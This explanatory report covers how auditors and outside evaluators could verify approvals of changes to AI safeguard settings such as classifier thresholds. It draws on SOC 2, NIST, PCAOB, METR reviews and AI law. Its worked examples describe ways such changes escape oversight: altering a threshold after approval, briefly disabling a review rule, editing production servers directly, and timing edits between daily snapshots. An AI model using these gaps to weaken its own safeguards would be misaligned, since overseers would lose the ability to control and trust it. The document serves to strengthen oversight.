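A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a year, so only Type 2 provides evidence about the changes people made.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and CC8.1 covers changes. It requires a company to authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes "to infrastructure, data, software, and procedures to meet its objectives" (quoted in Cloudaware's *CC8.1*). In AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), each criterion comes with "points of focus", which describe what a good process usually includes. For CC8.1, they include approving changes before implementation and having a procedure for emergencies. An auditor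 can find that a company meets the criterion even if it doesn't follow every point.

CC8.1 doesn't require the approver to be a second person, or a human. The company writes its own controls to meet the criterion, and the auditor tests those. The auditor looks for a second engineer's approval if the control is "another engineer approves every pull request", but an AI agent's approval is enough if it is "every change passes human or automated review". The company also defines which systems the examination covers, and it may leave out the repository with the safeguard configuration.

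A SOC 2 report includes the wording of the company's controls. In the Type 2 report on ContractPodAI (2025), a contract-software company, the fourth section lists the criteria, the controls and the auditor's tests. The report also has a heading for subservice organisations, the suppliers that a company depends on. A code-hosting platform can be one of these, and a SOC 2 report may exclude a supplier's own controls from the examination.

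The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more specific requirements in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Five of them bear on Alice's change:

| Control | What it requires | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Review each controlled change, approve or reject it with its security effects in mind, document the decision and keep the record for a set period | The company has a record of the decision to go to 0.80 |
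| CM-3(1) | Use automation to block changes until the required approvals arrive, among other things | Alice can't merge before Bob approves |
| CM-5(4) | Enforce dual authorisation for changes to chosen components | Alice can't change the threshold alone |
| AC-3(2) | Enforce dual authorisation for chosen privileged actions | Carol can't switch off the review rule alone |
| AU-9(5) | Enforce dual authorisation for moving or deleting chosen audit records | Carol can't delete the log alone |

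In its guidance on CM-5(4), NIST expects both people to have the skills to judge whether the change is correct, and it suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. But none of the three dual-authorisation controls is in any of NIST's standard baselines, so a company can meet even the baseline for high-impact systems without two-person control. A company that adopts CM-5(4) still has to name the classifier settings among the components the control covers.

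A SOC 2 report is also a poor guide to whether a company meets NIST's controls. According to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, the accountants' mapping contains 385 links between SOC 2 criteria and NIST controls. Open Security Architecture had AI models rate the links independently and kept only 135.

### How an auditor tests approvals

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, publishes detailed rules on testing. SOC 2 examiners follow different standards, but the steps are similar. PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers audits of financial-reporting controls, and PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers sampling. An auditor who tests change approval works roughly like this:

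1. She follows one change from the first request to production and asks the people involved what they do at each step.
2. She gets a list of all changes in the period and checks that it is complete.
3. She draws a sample in a way that gives every change a chance of selection, ideally from the whole period.
4. For each change in the sample, she opens the record and checks who approved it and whether the approval came before release.
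5. She counts the failures, which PCAOB calls deviations, and decides whether the control worked.

If the company can't produce the evidence for a selected change, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation, even though someone may have approved the change. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was properly authorised although its record doesn't show the approval.

The auditor also has to consider whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do it well. GitHub would accept an approval from a web designer with write permission, but an auditor who applied this rule to the threshold file would ask what the reviewer knew about the classifier. In a financial audit, she probably wouldn't review changes to that file, because she tests the controls that matter for the accounts. Those usually cover changes to billing software but not to a classifier.

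The auditor can miss an unapproved change even when it is in her sample. If she draws the one that Alice raised to 0.80 after Bob approved it, and her worksheet has columns only for the approver and the two dates, she will pass it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The worksheet also needs a column for whether the approved version matches the merged one.

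### What no exceptions in 25 means

Suppose the company made 2,000 changes in a year and one of them had no approval. The auditor picks 25 at random, a common size in SOC 2 work. The chance that she picks the unapproved change is:

25 / 2,000 = 0.0125, or 1.25%

She would have to check 1,900 changes for a 95% chance of finding it. But auditors don't use samples to find a single bad item. They use them to estimate how often a control fails, and 25 changes give only a rough estimate. If a share *p* of all changes lacks approval, the chance of seeing none in the sample is (1 − *p*)²⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

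(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

A clean sample of 25 is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 11%. Around 225 of the 2,000 changes could lack approval, and the auditor would still see a perfect sample one time in twenty. Larger samples give these results:

| Sample size | Chance of picking the one unapproved change | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if the sample is clean |
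|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 3% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 15% | 1.0% |

(The bounds assume a very long list. For 2,000 changes they are slightly lower.)

The second row matches an example in the sampling standard. If the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items, she may accept the control. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, which would put the upper bound at about 7.7%, above the 5% limit.

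The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when she has other evidence. At 5%, up to 100 of the 2,000 changes could go unapproved. That can be acceptable for invoices, where a missing signature often has no effect on the accounts and most errors are small. But a single unapproved change to 0.80 can disable much of a classifier's protection for every user, so a low average failure rate provides little assurance.

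The auditor can avoid this by testing safeguard changes separately. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, lets her select specific items because they are risky or important. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 changes affect safeguard configuration. A random sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Testing all 40 instead means checking only 15 more changes, and it eliminates sampling error for safeguard changes. She can't draw conclusions about the other 1,960 from the result, and somebody first has to identify the 40. That person could easily miss a change that adds `internal_use: true` to a feedback platform's settings.

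An auditor can give a favourable opinion even after finding unapproved changes. The PCAOB notes that a control can count as effective despite some deviations. SOC 2 examiners can also give a favourable opinion when they find exceptions, which they list with their test results. A customer who reads only the opinion page could miss an unapproved change that the auditor reported.

### Testing every change

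A program can retrieve every merged pull request and its reviews from GitHub and check all 2,000 changes with little human effort. The PCAOB lists effective automation as one reason to test a whole population. PCAOB (2024) adopted amendments to its standards for this kind of technology-assisted analysis.

Testing every change removes sampling error, but the result still depends on what the program compares and where its list of changes comes from. Suppose the company made three bad changes during the year. In the first, Carol merged a pull request without approval. In the second, Alice pushed a threshold of 0.80 after Bob had approved 0.60. In the third, someone raised the threshold directly on a production server.

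| Test | Merged without approval | Approved at 0.60, merged at 0.80 | Edited on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 25 pull requests | 1.25% chance | 1.25% chance, if the auditor compares versions | Never found |
| Query that counts approvals on every pull request | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Query that compares approved and merged content | Found | Found | Missed |
| The same query, plus a match of production's files to approved commits | Found | Found | Found, if a record of the edited file survives |

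The server edit has no pull request, so it isn't on the list that the auditor samples or the program queries. An auditor looking for unrecorded purchases has the same problem because, as the PCAOB explains, she can't find missing entries by sampling existing ones. She can start from later payments instead, since the company still had to pay for the goods.

The equivalent test for a safeguard starts from production. The auditor gets a log of every settings file the servers loaded, with each file's hash and load time. She matches each hash to a merged commit, and each commit to an approval. A hash that matches no commit means somebody changed the file outside the repository. The test is only as reliable as the company's production records. If the company saves one snapshot a day, an engineer can raise the threshold at noon and restore it at five without the change appearing in the records.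 Settings in a live database need their own log.

The auditor should also build her list of changes from the commits on the main branch rather than from pull requests. Anyone who can bypass branch protection may be able to push a commit without a pull request, and a query over pull requests would miss it. If she recorded the branch's latest commit ID at her last visit, she can also tell whether somebody has since rewritten the older history.

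### Records that the company or its platform produced

Nearly all the evidence in such an audit comes from the company under examination. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, ranks evidence from independent sources above internal evidence, evidence the auditor obtains herself above evidence she is given, and originals above copies. When the company produced the information, the auditor has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. When the PCAOB inspected auditors' work in 2021 and 2022, 17% of the deficiencies it identified involved too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of data.

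GitHub's records don't clearly belong to either category. If the company runs GitHub on its own machines, it produces the log itself. If GitHub hosts the log and an owner exports it, the export resembles a bank statement that a company downloads and passes on. A newer paragraph in the evidence standard covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB (2025). Its wording is general, so applying it to GitHub's log is an inference.

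The usual kinds of evidence answer the five questions to different degrees:

| Question | Screenshots of the pull request and the settings | Export of reviews and logs | Signed attestation made at the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | The account on the page | The account, for every change in the export | The account or key, if the format includes the approver |
| What exactly was approved? | Often unclear | Commit IDs that the auditor can compare | A commit ID or tree hash |
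| Did approval come before production? | Time of approval only | Times of approval and merge; deployment needs another export | Approval came before the merge, if the attestation includes it; deployment needs another record |
| Which rule was in force? | The rule on the day of the screenshot | Changes to the rule, as far back as the log goes | The rule at the merge, if the format includes it |
| Who could have altered the record? | Whoever took the screenshot | Whoever ran the export or handled the file | Whoever controls the signing key |

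A screenshot of the settings page is quick to make but easy to crop. It is better evidence if the auditor watches Carol open the page, but the auditor still learns only about that moment, and the PCAOB warns that people may work differently while being observed. Neither method would reveal that Carol switched the rule off for three minutes in March.

An export covers the whole period and lets the auditor test every entry. She should ask for the exact query that produced it, compare the number of rows with the number of commits on the main branch and, if possible, run the query herself with read-only access. GitHub deletes audit-log entries after 180 days, so an auditor who comes once a year will find about half the year missing unless the company has kept copies.

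A signed attestation adds protection against later editing, and the auditor can verify the signature herself. If the company requires one for every commit, a missing attestation is easy to spot. But a program that Carol controls can sign a false statement, and a summary attestation might not name Bob.

Interviews help the auditor understand the process, but the PCAOB doesn't consider them sufficient on their own. It ranks tests of a control by the evidence they usually produce, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. For a review rule, the auditor could have somebody try to merge an unapproved change and see whether GitHub blocks it. If it does, that is strong evidence that the rule worked that day.

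An auditor can't give an opinion on a company's financial-reporting controls if the company restricts the scope of her work. She has to withdraw or state that she is not giving an opinion.

### What AI companies have shown outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI companies mostly examine models and arguments about risk, and they have no comparable standards to follow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report at two levels of access.

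The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which they call "relatively lightweight", covered the report's section on misalignment and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The public version's contents list shows a passage on pull-request reviews in this section, under "Blocking interventions". The reviewers could judge whether that passage supported Anthropic's argument, but they had no pull requests or approval logs to check it against. In a financial audit, this would be close to relying on interviews, because all the evidence came from the company's own statements.

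METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. The staff reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

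With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the wider assessment. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

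Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, so the redactions alone don't make METR's conclusions unreliable. Unlike readers of METR's two reviews, though, readers of an audit opinion can look up what the auditor had to test. The reviews also covered other subjects, and none of the data they describe would show who approved a change to a safeguard.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, but there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such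 access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require it to redact some sensitive findings.

Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Funding is less settled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That doesn't make Accenture's findings unreliable, but readers would need to know the terms of the arrangement to judge how free Accenture is to publish unwelcome findings.

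Embedded evaluators could test approvals if they had a precise claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing in other industries and proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A suitable claim would be that, since 1 January, no change to a classifier threshold has reached production before a second person approved that exact version. An evaluator could then list the files that production loaded, trace each one to an approval, and ask the approvers what they thought they were approving.

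An ordinary employee's access might not be enough for this. On GitHub, only an organisation's owners can read the audit log, so an evaluator with an engineer's permissions couldn't see that Carol had switched the rule off and on again. The evaluator would need read access to that log and to the deployment records, preferably without the power to change either.

### Whether the law requires approval records

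Neither the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 specifically requires a company to record who approved a change to a safeguard.

The EU Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to document their safety mitigations. They also have to track the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Switching off a biological-weapons classifier would probably count as a key decision, but a routine edit from 0.50 to 0.80 might not. The Code doesn't require a record of the approver's name, the exact version or the time of approval.

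SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including their mitigations and internal governance. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. These duties apply to the published documents, so a company can change a threshold without triggering any of them.

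METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on both the Code and SB 53, shows how general such commitments can be. Its summary includes a commitment to "detailed records throughout the model lifecycle". It also calls for a full new risk assessment when a model's configuration changes materially, which might include disabling a classifier. A company could do both without keeping a record that Bob approved the change.

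SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because it prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. This gives a developer a legal reason to keep evidence of approvals, but only if its framework promises that a second person approves every safeguard change and the developer says it keeps that promise.
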